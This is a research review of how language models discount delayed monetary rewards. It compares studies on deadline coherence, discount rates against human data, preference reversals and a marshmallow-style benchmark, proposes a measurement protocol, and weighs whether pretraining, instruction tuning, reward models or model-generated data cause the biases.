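Rios-Sialer and colleagues tested whether models can keep track of when rewards arrive, which is worth checking before measuring how they weigh rewards over time. Each of their 960 prompts offered $20,000 in six months or a larger sum ($100,000, $300,000 or $500,000) in ten years. A tenth of the prompts set no time horizon. The rest told the model to choose the option with the greatest benefit within a stated horizon, from one month to 50 years. Each combination of larger sum and horizon appeared in eight framings, such as a personal decision or one by a committee, with the options in both orders and with two styles of label. Thirty models answered every prompt, giving 28,800 answers.

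The one-, two- and five-year deadlines are the important ones because only the $20,000 can arrive by then. Anyone who understands the question takes it, whatever their discount rate, since a payment in ten years is worth nothing for a goal with a two-year deadline. Rios-Sialer and colleagues call this choice *coherent*. The table shows how often models chose the larger sum, so the right answer in the first three columns is 0 per cent. The last two columns have no right answer, but their figures should match.

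| Model | 1 year | 2 years | 5 years | No deadline, larger sum listed second | No deadline, larger sum listed first |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507 | 47% | 50% | 53% | 92% | 100% |
| Qwen3-4B | 55% | 82% | 92% | 100% | 98% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0% | 0% | 0% | 94% | 17% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 0% | 0% | 0% | 96% | 92% |
| GPT-5.4 | 0% | 1% | 3% | 92% | 83% |

In about half of the cases, Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507, a version of Qwen3-4B that answers without a separate reasoning stage, chose money that couldn't arrive in time. This was because it nearly always took the option that came first, so swapping the order changed its answer in at least 94 per cent of pairs at these deadlines. Raising the larger sum from $100,000 to $500,000 made almost no difference.

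The original Qwen3-4B did worse. It chose the larger sum more often as the deadline moved from one year to five, as if a longer deadline were a general hint to think long-term. Only commercial models reached 95 to 100 per cent coherence, including the Claude models, Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-5.4 and o3. Most open models of about Qwen3-4B's size or smaller scored below 50 per cent.

Rios-Sialer and colleagues doubt that the Claude models reason about delivery dates, and think the models follow a fixed rule of taking the short-term option for any deadline under ten years. The switch at ten years is weak evidence for this, because the larger sum always arrived after exactly ten years, so a model that compared the dates correctly would switch there too. The better evidence is that Sonnet 4.6 and the smaller Haiku 4.5 began to follow the order of the options at deadlines of 20 and 50 years, when both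 payments arrive in time. Opus 4.7 did not, and its answers on these prompts are almost indistinguishable from correct reasoning. Moving the larger payment to three years would distinguish a fixed ten-year rule from reasoning about dates, since a model with that rule would still take the short-term option at a deadline of five years, even though the larger payment would arrive in time.

The table also shows that coherence and a stable preference are separate properties. Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507 fails the deadline test but has a stable preference for the larger sum when there is no deadline. Sonnet 4.6 passes the deadline test but has no stable preference. A developer who ran only one of the tests would misjudge one of these models.

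Even the steady preferences reveal little about how patient the models are. Growing $20,000 in month six into $100,000 by year ten requires a return of about 18 per cent a year, and growing it into $500,000 requires about 40 per cent. A model could discount the future much more steeply than a bank would and still choose to wait. Of the four models examined closely, only GPT-5.4 was strongly sensitive to the amount. It chose the larger sum 62.5 per cent of the time at $100,000 and always at $300,000 or more. For the other three, the offers were mostly too generous to locate an indifference point.

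### A protocol for developers

The following procedure combines the instruments with checks for the problems above. It needs only the ability to send questions to the model.

1. **Fix the setting.** Use the system prompt, reasoning mode and sampling temperature that users will get, and no persona. Write each question in three versions: the model's own choice, advice to a user, and a prediction of what most people would choose.

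2. **Check comprehension.** Include pairs in which waiting brings nothing, such as $54 today or $54 in 117 days. Add deadline questions in which the later payment arrives after three, seven or ten years, and questions with a stated interest rate. If the model gets fewer than about 95 per cent of these right, report that result and don't calculate k.

3. **Measure impatience on a grid.** Choose new amounts and at least six delays from a week to several years. At each delay, offer eight later sums, from barely above the sooner one to many times larger. Ask everything in both orders, ten times each. With three versions of the wording, this makes 8 × 6 × 2 × 10 × 3 = 2,880 answers. The cost is modest: Malberg and colleagues spent $793.55 on model access for their entire project.

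4. **Look at the choices before fitting anything.** The share of answers in favour of waiting should rise with the later sum and fall with the delay. The manual for the beezdiscounting software, *Behavioral Economic Easy Discounting* (2025), includes a check for unsystematic discounting as well as fits of both the hyperbolic and the exponential formula. Report how many delays had no indifference point, and whether the model always waited or never did.

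5. **Test for reversals.** Offer pairs a week apart with the sooner payment today, in 30 days and in a year. Use premiums from 1 to 50 per cent in small steps, so as not to miss a mild bias. Count switches in both directions and estimate β from the smallest later sums the model accepts.

6. **Vary the assumptions.** Repeat a part of the grid with statements that payment is certain, that the sums keep their purchasing power, or that the later payment has a 5 per cent chance of failing. If k moves a lot, much of the apparent impatience was an allowance for risk or inflation.

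7. **Estimate the uncertainty by question.** Ten answers to the same question are not ten independent pieces of evidence, so draw random samples of whole questions when calculating confidence intervals. Report each wording and each order separately.

8. **Repeat the test on saved versions of the model and on people.** Versions from before and after each stage of training show where a preference changed. A few hundred people should answer the same questions in the same wording, since published human figures come from other amounts, other delays and sometimes real money.

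## How models' choices over time compare with people's

Most comparisons between models and people take their human figures from an older experiment that used different amounts, delays or instructions. This matters because a model can look patient next to one group of people and impatient next to another. The studies also measure different things. Some estimate how steeply a model discounts, some fit a curve to its choices, and some check whether it reverses an earlier choice to wait. A model can resemble people in one of these respects and differ in the others.

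### How steeply models discount

The most patient models are those that Rios-Sialer and colleagues tested with the 27-item questionnaire in 2026. With the default prompt, the models' k ranged from 0.0016 to 0.0025, while people without a drug habit in the 1999 study averaged 0.013. Rios-Sialer and colleagues put the gap between models and people at three to eight times.

The eightfold gap comes from only a few answers, because each of the questionnaire's nine rates is about 2.5 times the one before. If two choosers followed the hyperbolic formula exactly, one with a k of 0.0016 and the other with a k of 0.013, they would disagree only on the six of 27 items at rates of 0.0025 and 0.006. If the more patient chooser changed its answers on the three items at 0.0025, the gap would shrink from about eight times to a little over three.

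Choosing which human figure to compare the models with is a bigger problem. Goli and Singh found in 2023 that GPT-4 was far more impatient than people, which seems to contradict the newer result. The table shows both results as the value today of $100 received in a year. The rows with a k are rough estimates because they extend the hyperbolic formula beyond the questionnaire's longest delay, which is about six months.

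| Chooser | Measured rate | Value today of $100 in a year |
|---|---|---|
| People, in the experiments that Goli and Singh cite | 4% to 30% a year | $77 to $96 |
| Claude and Gemini, questionnaire | k = 0.0016 | $63 |
| Qwen3-4B, questionnaire | k = 0.0025 | $52 |
| GPT-4 in 2023, dollars, in English | 119% a year | $46 |
| People without a drug habit, questionnaire | k = 0.013 | $17 |
| Qwen3-4B, titration | k = 0.018 | $13 |

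GPT-4 and Claude are fairly similar in patience. One looks impatient and the other patient mainly because the researchers compared them with different groups of people, and those groups differ from each other far more than the models do. The 1999 participants chose between small sums over weeks and months, and people tend to demand very high returns for waiting in such choices.

The models were more patient than people on the questionnaire, where both at least answered the same items. But Qwen3-4B, which appears in the table twice, was more patient than the 1999 participants by one method and less patient by the other. The finding that models are "several times more patient than people" therefore comes from one questionnaire and may not hold for other ways of asking.

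Step-by-step reasoning made Qwen3-4B less willing to wait but made Qwen3-8B, a larger model from the same family, more willing. Rios-Sialer and colleagues describe the change in the smaller model as stronger present bias, but the questionnaire can measure only impatience.

### How easily the answers move

People generally wait more often for larger premiums and less often over longer delays, but most of the models in *Sparks of Rationality* (January 2026) didn't show this pattern. A discount rate means little if a model's choices don't respond to delay and reward.

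The same paper found much more orderly behaviour in choices between gambles. With reasoning enabled, Qwen3-4B switched from the sure sum to the gamble almost exactly where the gamble's expected value became higher. It also took stated probabilities nearly at face value, which people don't. Models that reasoned came closer to satisfying the basic axioms of rational choice, such as transitivity, which requires that a chooser who prefers x to y and y to z also prefers x to z.

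One possible reason for the difference is that a gamble includes all the information needed to calculate an answer, while a choice over time usually doesn't specify a discount rate. A model that defaults to maximising the expected payoff might therefore take the larger sum, however late it arrives. This would look like extreme patience, even though the model would be ignoring the delay.

Instructions about time produce equally uneven results. *Temporal Preferences in Language Models for Long-Horizon Assistance* (September 2025) gave 12 models from six companies eight questions, each offering a choice between a payment in one week and 20 cents in four weeks. The earlier payment shrank with each question, and each model returned only the number of the question at which it would switch to waiting. The researchers converted that number into a discount factor for the three-week gap.

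The researchers then told the models to be future-oriented or present-oriented and compared their average discount factors. The largest possible difference was 0.33, between factors of 0.95 and 0.62. Only DeepSeek-reasoner and grok-3-mini, both of which reason before answering, came close to it. Some of the others, including GPT-4o, discounted more steeply when told to be future-oriented. Grok-3 and Google's Gemma gave the same answer in every trial, while GPT-4o and the smaller of two Llama models varied in their answers to the same question.

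The two responsive models were also more willing to wait when playing a finance minister and less willing when imagining a national disaster. The paper interprets the disaster result as present bias under stress, but neither payment was immediate, and someone in a disaster has good reason to doubt that a payment in four weeks will arrive. When told to act as an AI, both models leaned towards later payments. Placing a person in Iran, the USA or Europe made no difference to any of the models' choices.

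The paper says it will compare models with human decision-makers, but its account of the findings gives no figures for people. The scale would have made the comparison difficult anyway, because it stops at a factor of 0.95 over three weeks. Applied repeatedly, that factor leaves a reward with about 41 per cent of its value after a year. The median German in the survey by Dohmen and colleagues wanted a return of about 30 per cent a year, which implies a three-week factor of about 0.985 and so more patience than the scale can record.

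The models' explanations are another reason for caution. DeepSeek's model switched at 14 cents on one occasion and at 16 cents on another. If each amount is treated as worth the same as the later 20 cents, k is about 0.020 in the first case and 0.012 in the second. One model's answers to the same question can therefore differ by more than many pairs of people do.

### Two ways to read a hyperbolic curve

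Ross, Kim and Lo fitted hyperbolas to models' choices in *LLM Economicus?* (2024), using models that developers have since replaced. Mazeika, Yin and colleagues published the more influential result in *Utility Engineering* (February 2025). They mainly asked whether a model's preferences are coherent enough to describe with a utility function, which gives every outcome a number on a single scale.

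Researchers had 23 models choose between pairs drawn from 500 outcomes, such as receiving a pet parrot, and asked about each pair in both orders. Larger models answered more consistently. In the largest, fewer than 1 per cent of sampled triples formed a cycle, in which a model prefers x to y, y to z and z to x.

Mazeika and colleagues measured time preference by asking models to choose between $1,000 now and other sums due in one to 60 months. A hyperbola fitted GPT-4o's choices closely, and the fit was better for larger models. They excluded models with inconsistent curves, so the result applies only to the remaining models.

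The hyperbola may fit larger models better only because they answer more consistently, since consistent answers lie closer to any suitable smooth curve. Showing that discounting itself becomes more hyperbolic would require comparing the hyperbola with the exponential and finding that the hyperbola's advantage grows with model size.

A hyperbolic fit also has two quite different implications. The table compares a hyperbolic chooser whose k is 0.05 per month (an illustrative value) with an exponential chooser who gives the same weight to a reward one year away.

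| Delay | Weight under the hyperbola | Weight under the exponential |
|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 95.2% | 96.2% |
| 1 year | 62.5% | 62.5% |
| 5 years | 25% | 9.5% |
| 20 years | 7.7% | 0.008% |

The first implication is inconsistency over time, as in the reversals between $100 and $110.

The second implication, which Mazeika and colleagues stress, is that the chooser gives substantial weight to the distant future. The hyperbola gives a reward 20 years away more than 900 times the weight that the exponential does. A model with such a curve might reverse its choices about next month and still care a good deal about what happens decades from now. The same curve could therefore raise concerns about both unreliable plans and very long-term goals.

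Their experiment supports the second reading better than the first. It included delays of up to five years, where the two formulas already differ a lot, although any claim about 20 years extrapolates well beyond the delays tested. Reversals are harder to infer because the $1,000 was always available immediately. A chooser might demand a high monthly return for any short wait and a lower one for any long wait, no matter when the wait begins. That chooser would produce the same hyperbola but never reverse a choice.

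Nor do the studies agree that models discount hyperbolically. The framing study found exponential discounting, and Rios-Sialer and colleagues treat the question as open.

### The $100 or $110 question

Bini and colleagues tested for reversals directly by asking models to choose between $100 and $110 a day later. They put two versions of the choice in the same prompt, one with the $100 due today and one with it due in 30 days, and instructed the model to treat them as separate. They asked each model 100 times and counted an answer as human-like if the model took the $100 only when it was due today. The table shows the results for the four largest models, all released in 2023 or 2024.

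| Model | Rational | Human-like |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 100% | 0% |
| Claude 3 Opus | 0% | 100% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 0% | 100% |
| Llama 3 70B | 7% | 93% |

Three of the four models thus showed a reversal nearly every time. But the label "human-like" is doubtful, because average human behaviour doesn't match the example behind the question, which Frederick, Loewenstein and O'Donoghue discussed in a 2002 review. At the pooled β for money, the average person would wait for the $110 both times. The hyperbolic formula gives the same answer, since taking the $100 today requires a k above 0.1, which is about eight times the average in the 1999 study.

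Some people reverse this choice, but 100 people would not all do so. The uniform answers from Claude 3 Opus and Gemini 1.5 Pro look more like the textbook account of people than like people's actual choices. Recall of the example could explain this, but it doesn't explain why GPT-4, which very probably learned from the same literature, never reversed.

Bini and colleagues treat each of the 100 repetitions as a separate participant, but all of them come from one model answering one question, so the result is weaker than it seems. The repetitions show that the model answers this question reliably, but they can't show whether it would reverse a choice between $63 and $68, or between two sums a week apart.

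Malberg and colleagues' test, which used newly written management scenarios, suggests that the wording matters. Gemini 1.5 Pro reversed every time on the famous question but had one of the lower scores on this test, between 0.11 and 0.18. The model was nominally the same, so a difference between model generations can't easily explain the gap. However, Malberg and colleagues also asked the two halves in separate conversations and used a seven-point scale, and either change could have contributed.

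### Waiting through repeated temptation

In all these tests, the model decides only once. In *Delay-of-Gratification as a Multi-Agent Survival Micro-benchmark for Long-Horizon LLMs* (September 2026), Manakina, Bogdanov and Lung had a model decide again every simulated minute. Their benchmark follows the Stanford marshmallow experiment, in which children could eat one treat or wait for a better reward. The model could eat at any point for a reward of 1, or wait 20 minutes for a reward of 2. Each new prompt included the time elapsed.

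Across 19,200 runs, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, a small commercial model, ate at once in 12.5 per cent, started to wait but ate before the end in 11.6 per cent, and waited to the end in 75.9 per cent.

None of the three discounting formulas predicts the late failures. A chooser who prefers a reward of 2 in 20 minutes to a reward of 1 now should find waiting even more attractive with only ten minutes left, because the immediate reward stays the same while the delayed one gets closer. This holds even for a present-biased chooser. Something else must have caused the model to stop waiting, such as randomness in its answers or the influence of other agents.

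If the model had about a 0.75 per cent chance of eating in each of the 19 minutes after the first decision, that would be enough to produce the observed share of late failures. Likewise, an agent that has to reaffirm its plan at every step of a long task can abandon the plan fairly often, even if it almost always sticks to it at any given step.

Most of the variation came from the age and level of craving for sweets that the prompts assigned to the model's character. Compared with an adult, a child had 66 times the odds of eating in any given minute, and an older person had more than seven times the odds. The odds for a character with a neutral attitude to sweets were 3 per cent of those for one who craved them. When Manakina and colleagues removed both age and craving from the prompt, the model waited to the end in nearly every run.

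The model on its own therefore showed hardly any impatience in this task. This is weak evidence about its discount rate, because doubling a reward in 20 minutes is a very high return. Any chooser with a hyperbolic k below 0.05 per minute should wait, and this threshold is thousands of times higher than the daily rates from the questionnaire. The children in the original experiment struggled because the treat was in front of them, and a line of text probably doesn't tempt a model in the same way.

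The odds of eating in a given minute were 22 per cent lower when the model couldn't see what other agents were doing. Requiring it to ask itself questions before deciding, rather than making the questions optional, raised the odds by 42 per cent. Extra deliberation made the model less patient here, as it did with Qwen3-4B on the questionnaire.

### Why the studies disagree

The table sets the main comparisons side by side. The dates are those of the papers, and the models are often older.

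| Study | Models | Choice | Human comparison | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mazeika and colleagues, February 2025 | GPT-4o and others | $1,000 now or another sum in 1 to 60 months | The hyperbolic curve often used for people | A hyperbola fits GPT-4o closely |
| *Temporal Preferences in Language Models for Long-Horizon Assistance*, September 2025 | 12, including GPT-4o and DeepSeek-reasoner | 13 to 20 cents in a week or 20 cents in four weeks | No figures in the findings | Two models follow instructions about time |
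| Bini and colleagues, January 2026 | 12, from 2022 to 2024 | $100, or $110 a day later | A published example | Three of the four largest models reverse |
| *Sparks of Rationality*, January 2026 | Several families, with and without reasoning | Earlier or later sums at varied delays and premiums | The pattern expected of people | Most models don't follow the pattern |
| Rios-Sialer and colleagues, June 2026 | Claude, Gemini and Qwen3 | The 27-item questionnaire | 60 people in 1999 | Models are more patient |
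| Manakina and colleagues, September 2026 | Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 1 now or 2 after 20 minutes | The design of an experiment with children | Most runs wait to the end |

Some of the disagreement disappears when impatience is distinguished from the shape of the discount curve. GPT-4 discounted steeply in Goli and Singh's test and never reversed its choice in Bini and colleagues' test. These results are compatible because a steep exponential discounter would do both. Likewise, a model with a low k on the questionnaire could still have a hyperbolic curve.

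Much of the remaining difference between results comes from how each study measured preferences, and the clearest evidence is from models that appear in more than one study. GPT-4o had a smooth discount curve when Mazeika and colleagues combined many choices between two options, but it gave scattered answers on the eight-question test, which asked for a single switching point. These results are compatible because an average over many noisy answers can follow a smooth curve even if the individual answers are erratic. The average describes the model's general tendency, but a user who asks once gets one of the noisy answers.

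Prompts are harder to compare because the studies also differ in so many other ways. Within single studies, though, the effect of assigning a role is often larger than the differences between models and people that researchers set out to explain. Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite nearly always waits when answering as itself, but often gives in when playing a child who craves sweets. The k measured for the Qwen models may also reflect a role, since their default prompt assigned one.

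The effect of model generation is the least certain. Bini and colleagues found that newer models gave human-like answers about 27 percentage points more often than older models of similar scale across six questions about preferences, but only one of those questions concerned time. On that question, the share of human-like answers ranged from 0% to 100% among the four largest models, so model family mattered more than any common trend.

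Comparing GPT-4 in 2023 with Claude in 2026 doesn't isolate the effect of model generation either, because the researchers used different questions and estimation methods. To show whether patience has increased, researchers would need to ask successive models the same questions in the same words. The comparisons here also cover only models available by mid-2026, and those differ so much that newer ones could fall almost anywhere in the range.

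## Whether human data is the cause

GPT-4o discounts delayed money along a curve that researchers often use to describe people's choices, and several older models reversed their choice between $100 and $110. Neither result shows that the models learned this from people, because the researchers didn't vary the training data. One group has varied the training data in a study of 32 human-like biases, including hyperbolic discounting.

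### Swapping the instruction data

In *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning*, Itzhak, Belinkov and Stanovsky (2025) asked whether a finished model's biases come from pretraining or from instruction tuning, the stage in which developers train it on example answers. They used two open pretrained models, OLMo-7B and T5-11B. OLMo's usual instruction data is Tulu-2, a collection of conversations between users and assistants, and T5's is Flan, which covers more than 1,000 language tasks. The researchers trained a separate version of each model on each dataset, a design they call cross-tuning. The two models trained on Tulu-2 should have similar biases if biases come from the instruction data, while the two versions of OLMo should if biases come from pretraining.

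They trained each of the four combinations three times, producing 12 models. Each run used a different random seed, which set details such as the order of the examples. The choice of seed substantially affected the results. For status-quo bias, the preference for leaving things as they are, OLMo trained on Tulu-2 scored −0.53, −0.44 and 0.27 in its three runs, on a scale from −1 to 1 where 0 means no bias.

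Each model's 32 scores define a point in a space with 32 dimensions, so the researchers could measure which models lay close together. They used the silhouette score, among other measures. If a model's average distance is a to the rest of its own group and b to the other group, its score is

s = (b − a) / max(a, b)

An average near 1 means tight, well-separated groups, and one near 0 means they overlap. Grouping the models by pretraining gave 0.104, and grouping them by instruction data gave 0.028, hardly better than the 0.014 for random groups. An algorithm that chose its own two groups also reached 0.104. Six models that other developers had built from Llama2-7B and Mistral-7B showed the same pattern, with 0.096 for pretraining and 0.014 for instruction data.

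Pretraining therefore mattered more than instruction data, but 0.104 is still a low score. On average, models with different pretraining were only about 12 per cent further apart than models with the same pretraining. OLMo and T5 differ in size and architecture as well as training text, so the experiment shows that something about the pretrained model shapes its biases, but not that the human text does.

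The table compares hyperbolic discounting with belief bias, which here means accepting a valid argument more readily when its conclusion is believable than when it is about made-up things.

| Model and instruction data | Belief bias, average | Hyperbolic discounting, three runs | Hyperbolic discounting, average |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo, Tulu-2 | −0.20 | 0.00, 0.01, 0.00 | 0.00 |
| OLMo, Flan | −0.23 | 0.01, −0.18, 0.00 | −0.06 |
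| T5, Tulu-2 | 0.08 | −0.02, −0.03, 0.10 | 0.01 |
| T5, Flan | 0.10 | 0.00, −0.03, 0.26 | 0.08 |

Belief bias clearly varies with the pretrained model, but hyperbolic discounting shows no pattern. Itzhak and colleagues treat scores between −0.088 and 0.088 as indistinguishable from zero, and all four averages for hyperbolic discounting fall in that range. The highest average is due to a single run that scored 0.26. The other two runs with the same model and data scored about zero.

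So the main finding doesn't apply to present bias, because these models showed hardly any bias whose source could be traced. They also may not have understood the questions well. They scored between 46 and 51 per cent on a standard multiple-choice knowledge test, where guessing gives 25 per cent, so some of the near-zero present-bias scores may come from random answers.

### How tuning can bring out a bias

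An earlier study by the same group, *Instructed to Bias* (Itzhak, Stanovsky and colleagues, 2023), seems to point the other way. It compared biases in pretrained models and their tuned versions, including the certainty effect. Many people prefer a certain $3,000 to an 80 per cent chance of $4,000, but prefer a 20 per cent chance of $4,000 to a 25 per cent chance of $3,000, although the second choice only divides both chances by four. The original GPT-3 scored 0.00 for this effect. An instruction-tuned successor scored 0.24, and a later one that had also learned from human feedback scored 0.67. Mistral's score rose from 0.03 to 0.29 with instruction tuning alone.

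The two studies are consistent if a pretrained model already has the tendency but shows it only once it can answer questions properly. Mistral's results hint at this. When the researchers added a few unrelated example questions to the pretrained model's prompt, such as whether it preferred a white or a black shirt, its score rose from 0.03 to 0.31 without further training, which is about the level of the tuned version. The other pretrained models' scores stayed low, however, so this can't be the whole explanation.

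Tuning doesn't always strengthen human-like biases. OLMo's score for belief bias fell from 0.04 to −0.32 when its developers tuned it. Most likely, pretraining has more influence on which tendencies a model has, while tuning affects how strongly they appear and sometimes in which direction. If so, a model could start reversing its choices over time after instruction tuning even if nobody in the instruction data did.

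Human ratings remain largely untested as a cause. The cross-tuning experiment didn't use any. *Instructed to Bias* compared GPT-3 models from before and after human feedback, but OpenAI hasn't published everything that changed between them.

### Sensible allowance for interest and risk

A model might discount the future for good reasons unrelated to imitating people, such as interest and risk. Interest explains only a little of the discounting. If savings earn 5 per cent, $100 in a year is worth about $95 today, but the questionnaire scores of Claude and Gemini imply a value of about $63. Risk could explain the rest only if the payment had a 34 per cent chance of never arriving. GPT-4 in 2023 valued the $100 at about $46, which would require a 52 per cent chance.

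Risk is a better explanation for the shape of the curve. Take the perfectly patient chooser that Ericson and Laibson describe, who doesn't know the constant daily rate h at which promises fail. Suppose this chooser considers high rates less likely than low ones, following an exponential distribution with an average of k. The chance that the promise still holds after D days is then

∫₀^∞ (1/k) e^(−h/k) e^(−hD) dh = 1 / (1 + kD)

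This is exactly the hyperbolic formula. The chooser would look like a hyperbolic discounter on any test given in a single day, including a reversal test that compares the choice between $100 today and $110 tomorrow with the choice between the same sums in 30 and 31 days.

This chooser behaves differently from a present-biased one only once time passes. With a k of 0.2 per day, the chooser takes $100 today over $110 tomorrow but plans to wait for the $110 when both payments are 30 days further away. By day 30, a month without a failure has lowered the expected failure rate to k/(1 + 30k), or about 0.029 per day. The $110 due the next day is then worth about $107, so the chooser waits as planned, while a present-biased chooser takes the $100.

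A researcher could test a model for this by continuing the conversation. After the model chooses to wait, the researcher would tell it that 30 days have passed, that the payer has kept every promise, and that the $100 is available now. Bini et al. and Malberg et al. let no time pass between their questions, so the reversals they found could reflect caution about unknown risks.

### Recall of famous experiments

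A model may also behave like the people in psychology studies because it was trained on papers about them. Yechiam and Tarabeih (2026), in *Mimicry Without Understanding*, showed that describing a bias to a model can be enough to produce it. They offered ChatGPT-4o and Qwen 2.5 coin tosses with a gain of $6 on one side and a loss of $2 to $10 on the other, and estimated how heavily each model weighed losses relative to gains. ChatGPT-4o weighed losses 1.09 times as heavily as gains when it was given no abstract, 1.79 times when given the abstract of a paper that reported strong loss aversion in people, and 1.04 times when given the abstract of a paper that found almost none.

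The prompt included an instruction to answer using only the information provided, which gave the models some reason to follow the paper. In another experiment, the prompt described participants' behaviour but didn't include that instruction, and the models still followed the behaviour described. Qwen weighed losses 1.74 times as heavily as gains after reading about loss-averse participants, and about 0.94 times as heavily after reading about participants who leaned towards gains. The results were almost the same whether the description mentioned 43 participants or 10,583.

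All this happened within a prompt and concerned losses rather than delays. If training has a similar effect, published discounting experiments could give a model the bias they document. This would still be a kind of inheritance from human data, but it would need a different remedy, because filtering out the writing of impatient people would leave the experiments in the training data.

In *Recognition, Simulation, and Refusal*, Bose (2026) tested for recall by repeating classic experiments with and without naming them, using either the textbook material or invented material with the same structure. One was Asch's conformity experiment, in which actors all give the same wrong answer about the length of a line before the participant answers. OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120B never followed the actors when the prompt presented the task as routine. When the prompt named the experiment, it followed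 them 83 per cent of the time with lines and 39 per cent of the time with invented symbols. In some of these answers, it stated the correct length and then gave the actors' answer anyway. Two Llama models hardly ever conformed, whether or not the prompt named the experiment.

The same design would work for the $100 and $110 question. A standing present bias should still appear when the prompt doesn't mention an experiment and the rewards are unfamiliar, such as sacks of an invented grain. A model that reverses its preference only for the textbook sums, or only when the prompt says the study is about present bias, is probably reproducing text from its training data. Naming the bias could also hint at the expected answer, as Bose acknowledges, so a prompt that uses invented rewards and doesn't name the bias is the most informative.

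Persona results are harder to interpret. Rios-Sialer and colleagues found that the heroin-user persona raised the discount rate k of both Qwen3 models by a factor of about 1.6 when they answered directly. In the 1999 study, real heroin users discounted about twice as steeply as other people. The models' increase could reflect recall of that study or general knowledge about addiction. It could also be chance, since a few answers can produce a factor of 1.6.

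Another approach is to use models trained only on text that predates discounting experiments. *A Language Model from 1913* (2026) lists several models trained on old text, including one with a cutoff of 1913 and Talkie-1930, with a cutoff of 1930. The first published experiment of this kind dates from 1981, so if Talkie reversed its choices, it could not be repeating the results. According to *Time Machine Experiments* (2026), Talkie's release includes a twin with the same architecture and training budget but trained on contemporary web text. The pair is a much cleaner comparison than OLMo and T5. However, the old and new texts differ in more than attitudes to waiting. In 1930, $100 was a large sum, and models tend to be more patient about large sums, so a researcher would have to adjust the amounts.

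### The training procedure and prudent advice

Reinforcement learning could make a model impatient even without human data. Many algorithms multiply a reward by a discount factor for every step it takes to reach. With a factor of 0.99 per token, a reward at the end of a 500-token answer is discounted to less than 1 per cent of its full value at the first token. Training in short episodes has a related effect, because the model cannot earn a reward for anything that happens after an episode ends.

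This habit may not carry over to choices about money, because the delays in training consist of tokens or actions, and a model takes no longer to choose $110 tomorrow than $100 today. Even if the habit did carry over to calendar time, a constant discount factor produces exponential discounting, which would make the model impatient but would not cause preference reversals. No published study seems to have tested whether the habit carries over. Someone could test this by training two copies of a model on the same tasks with different discount factors and then giving both the questions about money.

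Post-training that rewards prudence would have the opposite effect. Developers don't want an assistant that tells users to cash in their pensions, and if they reward careful financial advice, the model may learn to choose later payments itself. This fits the models' low discount rates on the questionnaire, but it fits GPT-4's impatience in 2023 less well, because that model had also been through post-training. If an open model became more patient during post-training, and its advice to users became more patient than its own choices did, training on financial advice would be the more likely source of the change.

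### Preferences passed on by other models

Much of the data in post-training now comes from other models. For example, Tulu 3 used ratings from GPT-4o, and ShareGPT, one of the datasets behind the community models in the cross-tuning study, contains people's conversations with ChatGPT. If an older model learned a time preference from people, its answers could pass that preference on to a new model, even if the new model's developer never hired human raters. The simplest route is imitation, in which the new model learns from answers that recommend taking the money now.

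A model may also inherit present preference from another model's outputs, even when those outputs seem unrelated to it. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) describes experiments by Cloud and colleagues in which a model told to be obsessed with cats wrote continuations of number sequences. A second model, trained only on the numbers, sometimes developed a preference for cats too. The paper's title attributes the effect to LoRA, a method that trains a small set of added parameters instead of the whole model. If that is right, full training may not transmit traits this way. Nobody seems to have tried the experiment with time preference.

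The reward model is another place where a preference can enter unnoticed, because developers usually build it from a pretrained language model. In *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026) examined ten reward models built from either Llama or Gemma. They asked what, in one word, is the greatest thing ever, and ranked every possible one-token answer by its reward. Models built from Llama leaned towards words about individual achievement and freedom, while those built from Gemma leaned towards words about love and relationships. In an earlier comparison of two reward models from the same developer, trained on the same preference data, one ranked "Freedom" highest and the other "Love". The pretrained models already showed the same difference before they were turned into reward models.

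The researchers then trained their own pairs of reward models on identical ratings. The gap between the Llama and Gemma models narrowed early in training and then stopped closing. It took roughly 100,000 comparisons to remove most of the gap, and models built from Qwen still differed from the other two at that point.

This is direct evidence that reward models carry values that didn't come from the raters, though the values concern achievement and affection, not time. It also makes it harder to test whether models learn impatience from ratings. If a model becomes more impatient during RLHF, the raters could be the cause, but the impatience could also come from the text that the reward model's base learned from, even if every rater was perfectly patient.

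### An experiment that could settle it

To find out whether human text causes present preference, a researcher could train several copies of a small model from scratch on the same text, except for passages about waiting. Those passages would come in three versions that match in length, vocabulary and sums of money. The table uses a character who can have $1,000 in March or $1,100 in June.

| Version of the text | What the character does | What a model that inherits it should do |
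|---|---|---|
| Patient | Plans to wait until June, and waits | Choose the later sum on both dates |
| Impatient | Plans to take the money in March, and takes it | Choose the sooner sum on both dates |
| Present-biased | Plans to wait, then takes the money in March | Plan to wait, then take the sooner sum |

The impatient and present-biased versions have to be separate so that the experiment can distinguish a high discount rate from a tendency to reverse preferences. The shared text should leave out published discounting experiments, because all the copies would learn the same textbook result from them. Varying the number of rewritten passages would also help, because nobody knows how many it takes to affect a model.

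Researchers would tune each copy on the same instruction data, then split it into two branches. One branch would learn from the ratings of people who were patient in a discounting test, and the other from those of people who were present-biased. Both groups would rate the same pairs of answers. Given what Christian and colleagues found, every reward model should start from the same base model, which should not be one of the copies. If the two branches then differed, the ratings would be the cause.

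The researcher would run the reversal test after pretraining, after instruction tuning and after training on the ratings, using the same method each time. *Instructed to Bias* measured pretrained models by the probabilities they gave to possible answers and tuned models by what they wrote, which makes the two harder to compare. Probabilities can be measured at every stage. If a model gives the sooner payment a probability of 60 per cent before a stage and 80 per cent after it, the logarithm of the odds has risen from 0.41 to 1.39, so that stage added 0.98. The researcher would have to keep step-by-step reasoning off or test it as a separate condition, because *Sparks of Rationality* found that turning it on changed how Qwen3-8B traded delay against reward, with no change in its training.

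Three runs per condition would be too few. In the cross-tuning study, hyperbolic discounting scores varied between seeds with a standard deviation of about 0.1. With that much noise, an 80 per cent chance of detecting a difference of 0.1 requires about 17 runs per condition, while a difference of 0.2 requires about five.

If the copies differed after pretraining, the pretraining text would be a cause, and comparing the three versions would show whether the models had picked up impatience, present bias or both. A difference that appeared only after instruction tuning would still come from the pretraining text, since all the copies had the same instruction data. If neither the text nor the ratings had an effect, the resemblance to people would need another explanation, such as the way models represent numbers, which the Arithmetic-GPT results suggest.

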